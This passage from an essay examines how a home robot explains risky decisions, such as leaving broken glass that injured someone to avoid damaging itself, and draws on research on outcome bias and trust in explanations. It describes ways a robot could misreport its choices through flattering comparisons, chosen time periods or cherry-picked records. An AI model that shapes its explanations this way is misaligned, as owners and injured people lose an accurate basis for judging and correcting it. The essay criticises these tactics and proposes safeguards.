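The robot vacuumed broken glass at 15:02 and damaged itself. Nobody entered the room in the next ten minutes, so the glass would not have hurt anyone in that time. The robot could not have known this in advance. At 15:01, it had recorded a 74% chance that somebody would walk in and get hurt if it left the glass there for ten minutes.

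In the message, the robot first admits that the damage turned out to be unnecessary, which the owner can already see. It then gives the forecast it relied on when it acted. This forecast is better evidence than a figure calculated afterwards, because the robot could not have adjusted it to fit the outcome. A sceptical owner would also need assurance that the manufacturer could not have changed it, so the robot could send a copy to an independent party before acting. The record has to cover the rejected options as well as the chosen one, or the robot could not use it to answer the owner's question.

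Describing both the 74 and the 26 reminds the owner that things could have gone differently. Considering both endings reduced the outcome effect in the flood story, though nobody has tried it with a robot's forecasts. A static grid with 74 of 100 figures in colour would show the proportions. A video of one imagined accident would be more vivid but could mislead, since Ancker and colleagues found that stories about people who suffered a side effect make it seem more likely. There is little reason to animate the grid, since Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024), in *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, did not find enough evidence to recommend it.

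The harder message is for someone who got hurt. Suppose the robot with weights gave the warning, and the person forgot it and stepped on the glass:

> You stepped on glass that the robot left on the floor. There may be more, so please keep away from the area. The robot warned you about the glass instead of vacuuming it up, which would have kept you safe but damaged the robot. Beforehand, it recorded a 0.1 per cent chance that somebody would forget the warning and get hurt, and it accepted this risk to avoid the damage. The manufacturer chose the settings that led to this decision. In 20,000 earlier cases with the same forecast, 60 people got hurt.

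The message describes the remaining danger and the safer option before giving any probability. It also states that the robot accepted the risk, and for what purpose. If it gave only the 0.1 per cent probability, the injury would sound like an accident that nobody could have prevented.

The last sentence can show that the robot made the wrong choice. A forecast of 0.1 per cent implies about 20 injuries in 20,000 cases, and chance alone would almost never produce 60. The true risk is closer to 0.3 per cent, which is above the tipping point of 0.24 per cent, so the robot should have vacuumed according to its own weights. A manufacturer with such a record should have corrected the forecast long ago, and having to include the record in every explanation would give it a reason to do so.

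A good record would support the claim of bad luck, but only if it includes all the cases with the same forecast. Otherwise, a manufacturer could make the record look better by leaving out homes with children or by counting every uneventful minute as a separate success.

### Excuses, flattering comparisons and too much detail

Someone with a cut foot may hear "0.1 per cent" as an excuse. No study has tested how people react when a robot that hurt them quotes its forecast. The nearest evidence comes from the flood story, where the expert's low figure reduced blame.

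People are poor at telling whether an explanation deserves their trust. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which users rated unfaithful explanations, which misrepresent how the model reached its answer, as trustworthy as faithful ones when they saw them in isolation. According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a confident tone increases trust even in wrong answers, while a hedged tone lowers it. A designer who chose whichever wording drew the fewest complaints could therefore end up with a robot that excuses bad decisions convincingly.

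A better test would include a good and a bad decision, each with a lucky and an unlucky outcome. A useful explanation should lead people to judge the bad decision more harshly than the good one and give less weight to the outcome. An explanation that reduces blame in all four cases is persuasive but doesn't help people judge the decision.

Even an accurate figure explains only why the robot expected no injury, not why the person should bear a risk to save the manufacturer's product or the owner's money. A person who objects to bearing that risk is objecting to the weights, so the message names who chose them.

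The robot can also make its decision look better than it was by choosing a favorable comparison. After the injury, it could truthfully report that the person would have been in far more danger without a warning. This compares the warning with doing nothing and leaves out vacuuming, which was safer than both. The designer can prevent this by requiring that, after any harm, the explanation include the option that had the lowest chance of that harm. This rule should be set in advance, because a robot that chooses its comparison afterward can nearly always find one that makes its decision look good.

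The choice of period can also bias the explanation in the robot's favour. If the owner of the needlessly damaged robot asked why it did not wait a moment, quoting the 74 per cent figure for ten minutes would make the damage look more sensible than it was.

Finally, a message with every relevant number may overload people, as reward bars combined with saliency maps seemed to. In the study by Sheidlower and colleagues, people felt better informed with more information (r = 0.27), but the amount had almost no effect on how comfortable they were with the robot doing the task. One remedy is to start with a short version and give the rest on request:

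> The robot will warn the person about the glass instead of vacuuming it, to avoid damaging itself. There is a 0.1 per cent chance that somebody forgets the warning and gets hurt.

This leaves out the phone call, the dirty floor and the weights, but keeps the rejected option, the risk to people and the norm that determined the choice. If the designer had to shorten it further, they should cut the risk to people last. "The robot will warn the person about the glass" is easy to understand, but would give the owner no reason to fetch a broom.
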